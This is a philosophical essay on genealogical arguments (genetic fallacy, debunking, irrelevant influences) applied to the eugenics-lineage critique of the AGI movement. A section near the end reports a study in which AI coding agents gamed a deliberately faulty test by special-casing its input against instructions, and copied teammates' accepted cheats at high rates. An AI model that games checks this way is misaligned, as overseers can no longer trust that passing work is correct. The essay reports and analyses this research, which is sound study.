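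Both arguments have negative versions. If the cat's being *under* the mat caused you to believe that it is on the mat, your belief is false, though Klement's example of how this could happen requires an elaborate set of mirrors. A belief is probably false if it was produced by an anti-reliable process, which yields far more false beliefs than true ones. A teenager who believes the opposite of whatever his parents believe may be using such a process, if his parents are usually right. An argument that religion is false because of its origins would need something similar, and Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, consider versions that posit "falsehood-tracking" mechanisms.

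Anti-reliable processes are rare, however. Most bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, are merely haphazard. Klement's favourite example is the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and so gets about half of them right. If we learn that somebody got a belief from an eight-ball, we learn that she has no good reason for it, but not that it's false. This is why Klement thinks it's much easier to support a belief by its origin than to refute it that way.

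"Right half the time" can be misleading, because a random answer doesn't change the probability of a claim. Suppose a woman asks the eight-ball whether her lottery ticket will win, and the answer is yes. Her chance of winning is still one in ten million, because a yes was just as likely for a losing ticket. So once we discredit the origin of a belief, we should go back to whatever the rest of our evidence supports. If the claim was very unlikely to begin with, we should think it almost certainly false because of those initial odds, not because the belief came from an eight-ball.

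This helps resolve an apparent disagreement between Boudry and Ward. Boudry says that if your friend claims the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you will stop taking the claim seriously. Ward imagines a man with paranoid schizophrenia who believes that someone is closely monitoring all his daily activities, and points out that people who care about him may well be doing so because he is ill. Both can be right, because the CIA taps very few people's phones, while families often keep an eye on relatives who are ill. The two beliefs have the same kind of origin, but they differ in how likely each is to be true, setting aside how the man came to believe it.

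Critics sometimes try to connect a belief's origin to its falsity by adding a general premise, such as "every belief that comes from paranoia is false". Ward notes that this makes the argument valid, but the added premise is either untrue or unestablished. He also imagines a man named Jason who correctly believes that the cube root of 27 is 3, but only because he hit his head as a child.

### Reasoning from the existence of a belief

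We often don't know what caused a belief and have to guess. Klement describes being sure that the 2004 Olympics would be in Athens without remembering how he learned it. He knows he rarely forms beliefs like this by guessing. The best explanation is that he read it in a newspaper or a similar source, so the belief is probably true. He reasons from the fact that he holds the belief to its truth. Klement calls this self-referential abduction, where "abduction" means inference to the best explanation.

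People argue this way about much larger questions. Moral intuitions are similar in most people, and some would say the best explanation is that we can all somehow detect moral truths. Others would say that whole communities have believed the Gospels for centuries most likely because the events they describe really happened. Klement endorses neither argument, but he thinks such reasoning is more common than philosophers realise.

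Anyone who argues like this has made the belief's origin relevant, so a critic can reply with a better explanation of how the belief arose. The critic might say that our moral intuitions come from our upbringing, or that people believed the Gospels because their neighbours would have shunned them otherwise. Klement calls these replies genetic counterarguments and considers them perfectly legitimate, though out of context they look like the genetic fallacy. If the critic is right, the original argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true.

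A critic can also undermine such an argument without offering a complete rival explanation. When a man in a business suit walks into a convenience store, we can infer that he'll probably buy something, but not if he is also wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol. Similarly, mathematicians who trust a new proof because their proofs are usually sound should trust it less if they finished it under great stress or pressure to publish.

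Ward defends a modest kind of genealogical critique, which we can use to decide which premises to check. In another of his examples, Jason argues that every animal living in the ocean is a fish, that dolphins live in the ocean, and that dolphins are therefore fish. The argument is valid, but if we learn that Jason got his first premise from teachers who knew nothing about dolphins, we have a reason to ask him for better evidence. He may have to give up the premise, or he may find good support for it. Ward thinks the critique was worth making either way, because it led someone to check.

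### Debunking arguments

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the usual form of an argument against a belief from its origin:

1. **Causal premise.** Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. **Epistemic premise.** That process doesn't track the truth of the claim.
3. **Conclusion.** The person's belief is unjustified.

Kahane calls such a process "off track". Someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin would be just as likely to hold the belief if it were false. Once she realises this, she has an undercutting reason and can't reasonably go on believing as before, but she doesn't gain a reason to believe the opposite. Kahane notes that sometimes the beliefs on both sides of a dispute have debunking explanations. According to *Debunking arguments* (Korman, 2019), philosophers have used arguments with this structure in debates about colour, free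 will, mathematics and time, among many others.

The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if they are right, the disease may only have drawn his attention to something he had good reason to believe anyway. It may also have led him to look for reasons, and those reasons may be what kept him convinced. Every belief also has irrelevant causes somewhere in its past. Kahane says Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this is no objection to relativity. A debunker has to show that the irrelevant cause explains the belief essentially by itself, with no contribution from anything that tracks the truth.

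Many everyday accusations fail this test. Someone who says "You only believe that because you grew up in the countryside" may be identifying just one of many causes, which may include excellent evidence that people in the countryside happen to see.

Debunking arguments are strongest against beliefs that rest on intuition alone. If somebody discredits Marx's motives, we can still assess his arguments. But most people who think that pain is bad have no argument for it, and it's hard to imagine what one would look like. If a debunker discredits the intuition, those people may have no other reason to hold the belief.

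This is why evolution worries moral philosophers. Kahane sets out an argument that Sharon Street published in 2006. Its causal premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value, because creatures that judged life to be valuable tended to leave more descendants than creatures that cherished death. Its epistemic premise is that natural selection favours whatever helps us reproduce, whether or not it is good. The argument also needs a third premise, which people often overlook, that there are objective facts about value, independent of anyone's attitudes. Without such facts, our values would have nothing to track or fail to track. Together, these premises imply that none of our beliefs about value is justified, including the belief that it's wrong to set fire to cats for fun.

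Street finds this conclusion implausible, so she rejects the third premise and concludes that values depend on our attitudes. Richard Joyce, who developed a similar argument about morality, accepts that our moral beliefs are unjustified and suggests that we keep them as useful fictions. So people can agree on the history of a belief, and that this history raises a problem, but still disagree about what to give up.

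Kahane thinks the argument has considerable force but is incomplete. People's values differ so much between cultures and over time that evolution alone can't plausibly explain all of them. If it strongly influenced only some of them, we should lower our confidence in just those.

### Where the debunking stops

Some philosophers use evolution to argue against particular moral beliefs they dislike. Many people think it's acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. Joshua Greene suggests that we recoil from pushing because our ancestors evolved an aversion to close-up violence, whereas diverting a trolley became possible only recently. Greene and Peter Singer take this explanation to favour utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall.

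But Kahane points out that evolution also helps to explain why we care about other people at all. Singer replies that evolution wouldn't have made us care equally about everyone, so that equal concern must come from reason. Kahane answers with the example of a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his own backyard. A neighbour complains that the man's grass is nothing special, and that if he's going to count grass he should count every blade in the world. The neighbour's reasoning is consistent, but the man would do better to stop counting. If evolution discredits our concern for our friends and family, extending that concern to everyone on Earth won't justify it.

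Srinivasan raises a more general version of this worry, which she had developed in *The Archimedean Urge* (2015). A debunker needs some principle that connects origins with justification. She thinks the most promising one is that we know something only if our way of forming the belief couldn't easily have led us to a false one. But philosophers are much more likely to accept this principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years. If beliefs that depend on such accidents are unjustified, so is belief in the principle, and the debunker has undermined his own argument. He then can't give us much reason to accept his conclusion, though Srinivasan notes that this doesn't show it to be false.

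She also doubts that we can describe "the process that produced the belief" neutrally. A critic might say she is a feminist because left-wing teachers indoctrinated her. She would say she formed her views by reflecting on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory. The critic's description makes the process sound unreliable and hers makes it sound reasonable because each of them chose a description that fits what they already think of feminism.

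I think these objections are strongest against sweeping arguments, because a critic who rejects every belief that depends on an accident of history would have to reject nearly all beliefs.

 A debunker with a narrower target, such as the moving cup at a séance, can avoid them.

### When an irrelevant influence should worry us

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences, while people who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Analytic sentences are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones are true because of how the world is. Cohen was disturbed that he might hold his view because of where he had studied.

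*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Every belief has some, so they can't all be a reason for doubt. Ronald Dworkin thought that none of them gives a reason for doubt, and that someone with good reasons for a belief can consider himself lucky that his upbringing led him to it. Vavova replies that if you learned that a hypnotist had made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you ought to become less confident, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

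In her main example, you take part in an experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. The experimenters then email to say that half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that influenced how they read the data, but they won't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably conclude that, because pet therapy works, you must have been in the half that saw no cues. An experimenter who also finds the data convincing doesn't have this problem, because she has no evidence that anyone tampered with her judgement.

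Vavova puts the chance that you saw the cues at 50%, but it may be higher. Suppose the cues favoured pet therapy and convinced everyone who saw them, while the data alone convinced half of the others. Out of 100 participants, 50 who saw the cues and 25 who didn't would be convinced, so the chance that a convinced participant saw the cues is two in three.

Vavova concludes that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good *independent* reason to think you are mistaken. To find out whether you do, you set aside the belief and your arguments for it, then look at what remains. For example, Cohen had always thought Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers. Since they led their students to opposite conclusions, at least one was misleading them, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. So he should have become less confident. If he had known that Harvard's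 professors were unusually charismatic and Oxford's were bores, he could have worried less.

White is more sceptical. In Vavova's account, he thinks Cohen should be bothered by the fact that intelligent people disagree with him, and that the story about universities adds nothing to this worry. He also warns that if we could keep a belief only with independent proof of our own reliability, we would have to give up almost everything we believe, since nobody can prove that they aren't a brain in a vat.

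Vavova has good answers to both points. If a dictator brainwashed an entire country, everyone in it would have reason to worry on finding out, even if nobody disagreed. And she doesn't ask for proof that we are reliable, only that we respond to evidence that we aren't. But her principle has an awkward consequence for people whose beliefs all rest on one conviction. Setting that conviction aside leaves them nothing to judge it by, so the principle gives them no reason to revise it. Vavova accepts this because she wants to deal with ordinary errors rather than total ones. Still, under her principle a fanatic seems to have less reason to revise a belief than someone who has built less on it.

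### Judging a concept by what it does

Some genealogical critics aren't trying to show that a belief is unjustified. Srinivasan argues that Nietzsche and Michel Foucault were mainly interested in the effects of our ideas, such as whose power they protect. On her reading, Nietzsche objected to modern morality because it holds back exceptional people, and didn't care much whether its claims were true.

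Her more recent example is the historian Samuel Moyn's argument that talk of human rights helped to legitimise Western intervention in former colonies, and distracted people from inequality by focusing on whether everyone has enough. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that we might as well blame justice or love for not having done more to improve the world. Srinivasan thinks this misses the point, because Moyn is trying to explain why the language of human rights has been so successful, and part of his answer is that it's useful to powerful states. If he's right, we may want to use other moral language alongside it, but it doesn't follow that people lack a right not to be tortured.

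Queloz (2018) notes in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons* that concepts and practices, unlike beliefs, are neither true nor false. Learning how we got one may give us a reason to keep it, a reason to drop it, or neither. People claim authority for some practices on the basis of their history, so historical findings can threaten that authority directly. For example, Catholic clergy trace their spiritual authority to the Apostles through an unbroken line of bishops, and a gap in the line would threaten it. In other cases, history matters because it reveals which problem a practice solved. If we still have the problem, we have some reason to keep the practice.

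But we may not still have it. Medieval towns rang an evening bell to tell people to cover their fires. A town that still rings the bell may do so because residents enjoy the tradition, and the bell now prevents few fires. Nicholas Smyth has pressed this objection, which Queloz calls continuity failure, against several histories of morality. Philip Kitcher, for instance, explains how morality helped people get along in groups of 50 to 150, where they could expect to meet again. His account tells us little about what morality does in a city of millions.

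Queloz suggests two ways around the objection, which work best together. One is to describe the original problem so generally that every society has it. The other is to trace that problem to needs people have everywhere, as Edward Craig did when he explained the concept of knowledge by our need to get information from each other. Queloz adds that the old conditions may survive in part of a society, such as a family or a football club, even if they have vanished elsewhere. Smyth worries that conditions broad enough to fit the modern world won't explain why morality arose.

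The objection applies equally to histories meant to discredit a concept. A critic who shows that a concept served to oppress people in 1900 still has to show that it does so now. Even if a historical argument meets this objection, it may be unclear what the argument gives us reasons for, as *How far can genealogies affect the space of reasons?* (2024) argues. For example, a history that shows why promising is useful may give us a reason to keep the custom without giving anyone a reason to keep a particular promise that has become pointless.

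### A four-question test

For beliefs, as opposed to concepts and customs, these debates suggest four questions to ask about any genealogical critique:

1. What process produced the belief?
2. Is that process insensitive to the truth?
3. Does other support for the belief remain?
4. Would the same reasoning condemn beliefs that the critic keeps?

Suppose a woman believes that reading in dim light will ruin her eyes. A friend tells her, "You only believe that because your father wanted you to go to sleep."

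The friend first needs evidence that the woman's belief came from her father and not from an optician or a magazine, and a plausible story about her childhood isn't enough. Even if the belief did come from him, she may have looked into the matter since then and found better reasons.

Next, would her father have said the same thing if it were false? If he would have said anything to get her to sleep, he probably would have. But wanting her to sleep doesn't settle this by itself, because he may also know a lot about eyes.

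If his warning was worthless, the woman should disregard it and consider her other evidence. She may have read a good medical study, in which case her belief no longer depends on what her father said. She may also remember hearing the same claim from a dozen friends, but that adds little if they all got it from parents who had the same trouble at bedtime.

To answer the last question, the friend has to say exactly what is wrong with the origin of the belief. If she objects that the woman simply took a parent's word for it, she should also doubt her own date of birth, which she knows in much the same way. But if she objects that parents will say almost anything at bedtime, her criticism holds without giving her a reason to doubt her date of birth.

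If the friend is right on all four counts, the woman should go back to whatever she would have thought about dim light if her father had never mentioned it. But this gives her no reason to think dim light is harmless. To give her one, the friend would have to show that what parents say at bedtime is usually false, or find evidence about how dim light affects eyes.

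## The eugenics lineage argument, premise by premise

Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper, which the journal First Monday published, is a genealogical critique. They ask why so many organisations treat building AGI as an obvious goal, and trace the answer back to eugenics, the project of improving the human population by controlling who has children. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, gives the argument in brief. It has roughly four steps:

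1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism in the twentieth century.
2. Transhumanism shaped the pursuit of AGI.
3. The old eugenicists' racism, classism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.
4. As a result, the movement's systems harm marginalised people and centralise power, while its members talk about "safety" to avoid answering for it.

Jaiswal (2025) reports in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These are good sources for steps 1 and 2, which are about what particular people did. They are less suited to step 3, because a collection of quotations can't show how widespread an attitude is.

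### From eugenics to transhumanism

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics* distinguishes positive eugenics, which encouraged people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children, from negative eugenics, which tried to stop other people from having any. California's negative eugenics programme sterilised some 20,000 people between 1909 and the 1970s. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. The second wave began when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. Its supporters would let individuals choose the changes. Gebru and Torres include transhumanism in this wave.

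The British biologist Julian Huxley connects eugenics and transhumanism. Dunér (2025) writes in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* that Huxley sketched a new religion for the future in February 1951 and called it Transhumanism. He used the sketch in a lecture that year and in a book of essays in 1957. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and according to Seen & Unseen, he was still warning in 1962 that "our present civilization is becoming dysgenic", the opposite of eugenic. Globaia says he developed transhumanism while he was president, which is eight years too late, but the mistake hardly matters because a leading eugenicist did promote transhumanism under that name.

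It is harder to show that later transhumanists got their ideas from Huxley. Their movement took shape between the 1970s and the 1990s, and Dunér writes that they don't usually discuss Huxley at length when they tell their own history. Bostrom has called transhumanism an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment, but people like to choose flattering predecessors, so his account is weak evidence. Torres notices that Toby Ord, a founding figure of Effective Altruism, writes about humanity's potential in much the same words that Huxley used about its destiny, but two people may describe the same hope similarly even if neither learned it from the other. In a later encyclopedia entry, Torres also traces transhumanism to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism.

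Dunér's working hypothesis is that transhumanism began as Huxley's vision and later became one that many people shared, which favours Gebru and Torres's argument. Still, step 1 is much better supported as a claim about who first promoted transhumanism than as a claim about what today's transhumanists took from Huxley.

### From transhumanism to AGI

The evidence for step 2 includes names, dates and sums of money. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the first book on AGI in 2007, and Goertzel wanted to create what he called "transhuman AGI". At a Truthdig event, Gebru said that reading Goertzel had surprised her because she had expected a subtle connection to eugenics and found a direct one. Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI" for the book, later co-founded DeepMind.

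Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* traces the funding of AI organizations. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the institute Yudkowsky founded. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis approached Thiel at his mansion for an investment after a 2010 conference on the Singularity. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

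Some of the links are weaker than they look. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Elon Musk's company xAI, but notes that the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose executive director advises xAI. The founders' beliefs also explain less of the AI race as others join. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, while Microsoft had reportedly invested $10 billion by 2023.

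The ambition to build AGI is also older than the transhumanist movement. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched AI as a field already aimed at "machines performing the most advanced human thought activities". Huxley's essay came out two years later, and the Extropians didn't organise until 1988. Gebru also sees eugenicist undertones in the early field, and mentions John McCarthy, who helped coin the term "artificial intelligence". She may be right, but that would link eugenics to AGI without going through transhumanism. The evidence shows that transhumanists named AGI, revived it as a goal and funded some of the first companies, but it leaves open whether others would have pursued it without them.

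### Whether the attitudes persist

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student, wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he liked the sentence, and he used a racial slur. Torres found the email in 2022 and published it the next year in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Torres also reports that another member of the list wanted to separate the white and Black races, and that a group of Extropians at MIT told new students in a pamphlet that the average woman there was less intelligent and less ambitious than the average man. Some people on the list, Torres adds, objected to both the separatist and Bostrom.

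In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom completely repudiates the message and says he apologised for it within 24 hours of sending it. He says he would let people who know more address whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. Many critics took this as a refusal to withdraw the original claim. He also quotes the outcome of an Oxford University investigation, which concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere.

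Bostrom's later publications are better evidence for step 3 than the email, though the email is the most shocking. It shows what one student wrote almost thirty years before Gebru and Torres's paper. Torres agrees that a single statement shouldn't define a person's life, and gives more weight to the later publications. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children than their more talented peers and so make the species less "brainy". In 2017 he and Anders Sandberg repeated that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies. They cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which argued that earlier studies had understated the trend partly by leaving out "nonwhites". Readers can check those citations, which can't be attributed to his youth.

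In another example, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people called PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn any. People who worked on AI scored highest, and people who worked on poverty or climate change scored low.

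All of this supports the claim that some influential people have expressed such views and that others have tolerated them. Torres says much the same, and grants that not every effective altruist or longtermist agrees with them. But the evidence doesn't establish that the views are widespread. At the Truthdig event, Torres said that once you start looking for these attitudes "they sort of pop up everywhere", but people who search decades of emails and blog posts for offensive remarks tend to find them. To show that the attitudes are unusually common, a researcher would have to read a random sample of the group's writing, count the cases, and do the same for another group, such as economists writing in the same years. Most of the examples also come from philosophers and bloggers, while step 3 is about the movement to build AGI, which includes many engineers.

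### Harm and the language of safety

The harms in step 4 are often well documented. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could build its filters. Investors walked away from Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the two companies' models performed poorly in those languages.

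These harms would be just as bad if Galton had never lived. They are also weak evidence for the lineage, since a company with no ideology might pay the same wages to save money. To connect step 3 with step 4, Gebru and Torres would need to show that prejudice affected the decisions, for example that a company treated similar workers better in a country its managers held in higher regard.

On safety, Jaiswal quotes their complaint that AGI companies can call themselves AI safety organisations while "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". This charge is serious if true, but it doesn't establish whether the dangers the companies describe are real. A factory owner could talk about the risk of fire to distract inspectors from wages even if the risk were real.

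The paper also contains an argument that doesn't depend on the eugenics lineage. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard methods, but they can't appropriately test an undefined system like AGI for safety. We can measure how often a program that detects a crop disease fails because its task is defined, but nobody can list every situation that a system meant to do any task might face. Meta advertised its model Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve maths problems "and more", and withdrew the public demo after three days because users were getting authoritative-sounding nonsense from it.

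Developers can reply that they test general systems on thousands of particular tasks and restrict their use for some others. But if Gebru and Torres are right, AGI looks more dangerous, and people who fear misaligned AI could use the same argument as it stands.

### Bad values

A reader might draw three conclusions from the lineage: that the AGI project has bad values, that its ideas about intelligence and human potential retain old assumptions, and that some specific alignment claim is false or unsupported. Gebru and Torres assert the first two but don't derive the third from the lineage, although some of their readers do. Applying the four questions from the end of the last section gives a different result for each conclusion.

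The value at issue is the hope of making beings better than ourselves. Gebru and Torres say this hope passed from eugenicists through transhumanists to the founders of AGI companies. Eugenicists' judgements about who was better closely followed the prejudices of their class and race, which would be good reason to distrust the hope if it had no other source, but it does. Someone who has watched a parent die of dementia can want a cure, and even a better memory than people have now, without ever having heard of Julian Huxley.

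The fourth question, whether the same reasoning would condemn things the critic wants to keep, is a bigger problem for the argument. Huxley also helped found UNESCO and was its first Director-General, so the same reasoning would count against UNESCO. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post that accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, asks whether everything that stems from John Rawls's philosophy is suspect because Rawls supported eugenics, and whether having a eugenicist for a great-great-grandfather would make its author one. My grandfather's ancestors are also mine, but any generation can drop the opinions of the one before it.

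This reply works against the inference from ancestry, but it doesn't address PELTIV or the 2017 chapter, which are not ancestors. The post also says that Peter Singer, whose ideas inspired Effective Altruism, isn't a eugenicist. Torres cites a 1985 book in which Singer and a co-author argue for killing some severely disabled infants. Whether or not "eugenics" is the right word for that, this is a current dispute about Singer's own views, which readers can settle by reading him.

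Some of the confusion comes from the word "eugenics", which has a broad sense and a narrow one. Torres says that philosophers classify transhumanism as "liberal eugenics". Bostrom says he doesn't support eugenics as commonly understood, but that bioethicists sometimes use the term broadly enough to include genetic screening for parents having IVF, which is established practice in many countries. He favours wide parental choice, including for some enhancements. In the broad sense, transhumanism is eugenics more or less by definition, and so is a good deal of ordinary medicine. A critic who uses the broad sense to link transhumanism to eugenics can't then condemn it for the forced sterilisation associated with the narrow sense. Torres tries to connect the two senses by arguing that a liberal programme would end up restricting freedom in practice, but that is a prediction, and it would be just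 as worrying if transhumanism had no historical link to eugenics.

### Old assumptions about intelligence

The critics' case is strongest here, because a concept can bring a value judgement with it. For example, a botanist who adopts a farmer's list of weeds also adopts the farmer's opinion about which plants are unwanted, and may never notice because the list seems only to name plants.

"Intelligence" may work in the same way. Torres reports that eugenicists helped develop IQ tests and used them to decide who was "feeble-minded". If people in AI inherited from eugenicists the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale, they may also have inherited the idea that higher-ranked minds are worth more. That would explain how someone could subtract points from a job candidate for having an average IQ and think of it as measurement.

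The process is fairly clear, at least where the citations survive, and there is good reason to think it insensitive to the truth about anyone's worth. The two ideas differ in whether they have other support. IQ scores can predict some things about people, such as how well they will do at school, and we can check those predictions regardless of who designed the test. Nothing similar supports inferring a person's worth from a high score. Tracing the lineage is therefore useful because it identifies a premise that people may have accepted without argument and shows that they need to give one.

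One way to test whether an argument depends on the inherited judgement is to replace the word "intelligence" with a description of what the system can do. Carlsmith's first premise already does this, since it is about systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy and persuasion. It includes no claim that these systems would be superior beings, or even that their abilities lie on one scale. The argument that humanity should welcome its replacement by machines because they will be more intelligent is weaker after the change, because being better at strategy and persuasion is not much of a reason for machines to replace us.

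The same substitution answers the fourth question. Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, reviews a book that extends the charge of eugenic legacies to AI in general. Gebru and Torres recommend building well-scoped tools such as the crop-disease detector, and they can still do so because a program that recognises blight on a leaf doesn't rank anybody. If everything that people call artificial intelligence had inherited the ranking of minds, the detector would have inherited it too.

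### Systems that exploit their scoring

Some readers go on to the third conclusion. *Against TESCREALISM* quotes an article by Dave Troy, who writes that fears of superintelligence are "rooted in a hierarchical and zero-sum view of intelligence", that no empirical evidence supports them, and that some people think they mirror ideas from race science and eugenics. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes a tweet in which Gebru says that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle by writing about "rogue AI" and citing people like Bostrom. She doesn't say in the tweet that Bengio's argument is wrong, but someone who takes the label for a refutation will have no reason to read his argument. Torres, at least, has agreed that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and so can't use the lineage to dismiss the whole subject.

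A more modest alignment claim is that trained systems exploit flaws in how people score them, which researchers call reward hacking. The boat that went in circles and caught fire is an example. The worst account of the claim's origins would be that people looked for reward hacking only because they feared a superintelligence, and feared a superintelligence only because of what they had read on transhumanist mailing lists. That process could easily have produced the belief even if it were false. Whether the belief is justified would then depend on the third question, whether other support remains.

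Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told the agents not to modify or bypass tests and not to write code that treated the test inputs as special cases. If they couldn't complete the task, they were to write ABORT and explain why. An honest agent had to accept a failing mark or report the fault. A cheating agent could pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer whenever it received the faulty test's input.

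In some conditions the agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, most of which carried a label of "accepted" or "rejected". These are some of the results for the OpenAI model that Vaid used in most of the experiments:

| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem, and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% (30 of 68) |
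| A team record with only honest work in it | 4% |
| A team record with a teammate's accepted cheat in it | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% (59 of 172) |

Whatever led Vaid to the question can't explain why the same model cheated 4% of the time with one record and 94% with another, when the instructions forbade the cheat in both cases. Someone who despises transhumanism could repeat the experiment and count the submissions, and Vaid says the code will be released with the published article. A critic who finds the word "cheating" loaded could replace it with "submissions that passed the faulty test against instructions" without changing any number in the table.

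The results also suggest that the study could have failed to confirm a fear. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

There are good objections to the study that have nothing to do with eugenics. Every task was a programming problem that nobody could pass honestly, so the rates don't measure how often agents cheat at ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Language models, rather than people, confirmed which submissions were cheats. The most interesting objection is that the agents may have been responding to mixed signals. One sentence about what counts as accepted raised cheating from a few percent to 44%,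 and agents often cited a teammate's acceptance in their reasoning as grounds for copying the cheat, so perhaps they took it as permission. Vaid thinks they copied the cheat partly for this reason and partly because the record showed them a method that worked.

If so, the experiment is weaker evidence of a hidden desire for high scores than of how easily an official-looking label can outweigh a written rule. Either way, it supports the modest claim, since the models passed a flawed test by doing what their instructions forbade. But it supports that claim only for some models under some conditions, and it falls far short of establishing Carlsmith's sixth premise. Troy would be right to say that nobody has observed a superintelligence taking over. That objection applies best to the step from a faked test result to a catastrophe, where the arguments are much weaker than the data in the table.

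On the fourth question, Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and researchers who check hiring software for racial bias rely on methods that descend from his work. If tracing a finding's origins to a eugenicist could refute it, their findings would be refuted along with Vaid's.

### The critics' own ancestors

The Effective Altruism Forum post traces the critics' ideas to Christian theology, much as the critics usually trace the ideas of others. In its account, the tradition begins with Catholic and royalist Anglican writers who attacked Calvinism in the early modern period. Romantic reactionaries took up their ideas in the nineteenth century, several literary movements carried them into the twentieth, and environmental and anti-globalisation activists gave them their modern form in the 1990s. The post gives this tradition an acronym containing nine Ps, and one reader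 asked whether the post was satire.

As history, the post is much weaker than Gebru and Torres's work, which draws on Huxley's essay, an archive of emails and records of who paid whom. The post had no citations, though its author promised them for later instalments, and another reader asked how anyone could check whether it was true. A third pointed out that Gebru and Torres don't oppose progress in general, so they may not belong to the tradition the post describes.

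Even if every link in the post's history were sound, it wouldn't follow that engineers can test a machine with no defined purpose, or that $1.32 an hour is a fair wage. Nearly everyone would reject those inferences, and anyone who does has to reject the matching inference from Huxley to reward hacking. Stronger evidence for a lineage improves the history, but it doesn't show that the ideas at the end of that lineage are false.

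Brennan suggests that the sensible part of Torres's call for a halt to technological innovation is the idea that we should avoid developing technologies that pose an outsized risk of harm. Brennan credits this idea to Bostrom. If a bad source discredited every idea that came from it, Torres would have to give up this one, which is one of the better reasons for wanting AGI stopped.

The legitimate use of genealogy also applies to both sides. Torres, for example, has called TESCREALism a secular religion. A theologian who believed that only God could bring about paradise had a reason to think it a grave fault to expect one from human effort. An atheist who makes the same accusation needs a different reason, such as evidence that people who expect paradise become careless about whom they hurt while pursuing it.

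## When a criticism of a shared premise reaches every position

Refuting a premise removes support from all the arguments that need it, and only those. Shared ancestry is a weaker connection, because two positions can have a common ancestor and nothing else in common that affects whether they are right.

Suppose an ice cream seller expects a good Saturday and an umbrella seller expects a bad one, both because the forecast is dry. They have never met, and they want opposite weather. If the forecaster used last week's chart by mistake, neither seller still has a reason for their expectation. The ice cream seller's sister learned the trade from the same mother, but she works in a cinema, where she sells about as much ice cream in any weather, so the mistake doesn't affect her plans.

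Undermining the premise doesn't make either seller's conclusion false, since Saturday may still be dry. Two arguments can also seem to share a premise when they share only a word, such as "dry". The ice cream seller needs Saturday to be mostly dry, while the umbrella seller's pessimism depends on there being no rain at all. News of a short shower at noon would therefore undermine only the umbrella seller's argument.

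### Two sides of one coin

Bender explains the coin comparison in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*. She says doomers and boosters both think that AI is imminent and inevitable. Doomers think it will kill us all and boosters think it will solve all our problems, but she considers these the same position with "just a different twist at the end".

Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con*, their 2025 book, attack the part that comes before the twist. Put together with their interviews, the argument runs roughly like this:

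1. "AI" is a marketing term for several kinds of automation, from programs that screen loan applications to programs that generate text. Using one name for all of them makes each look cleverer than it is.
2. The most impressive kind, the chatbot, produces likely sequences of words, and readers imagine a mind behind them.
3. So today's products give us no good reason to expect systems that could save or destroy the world.
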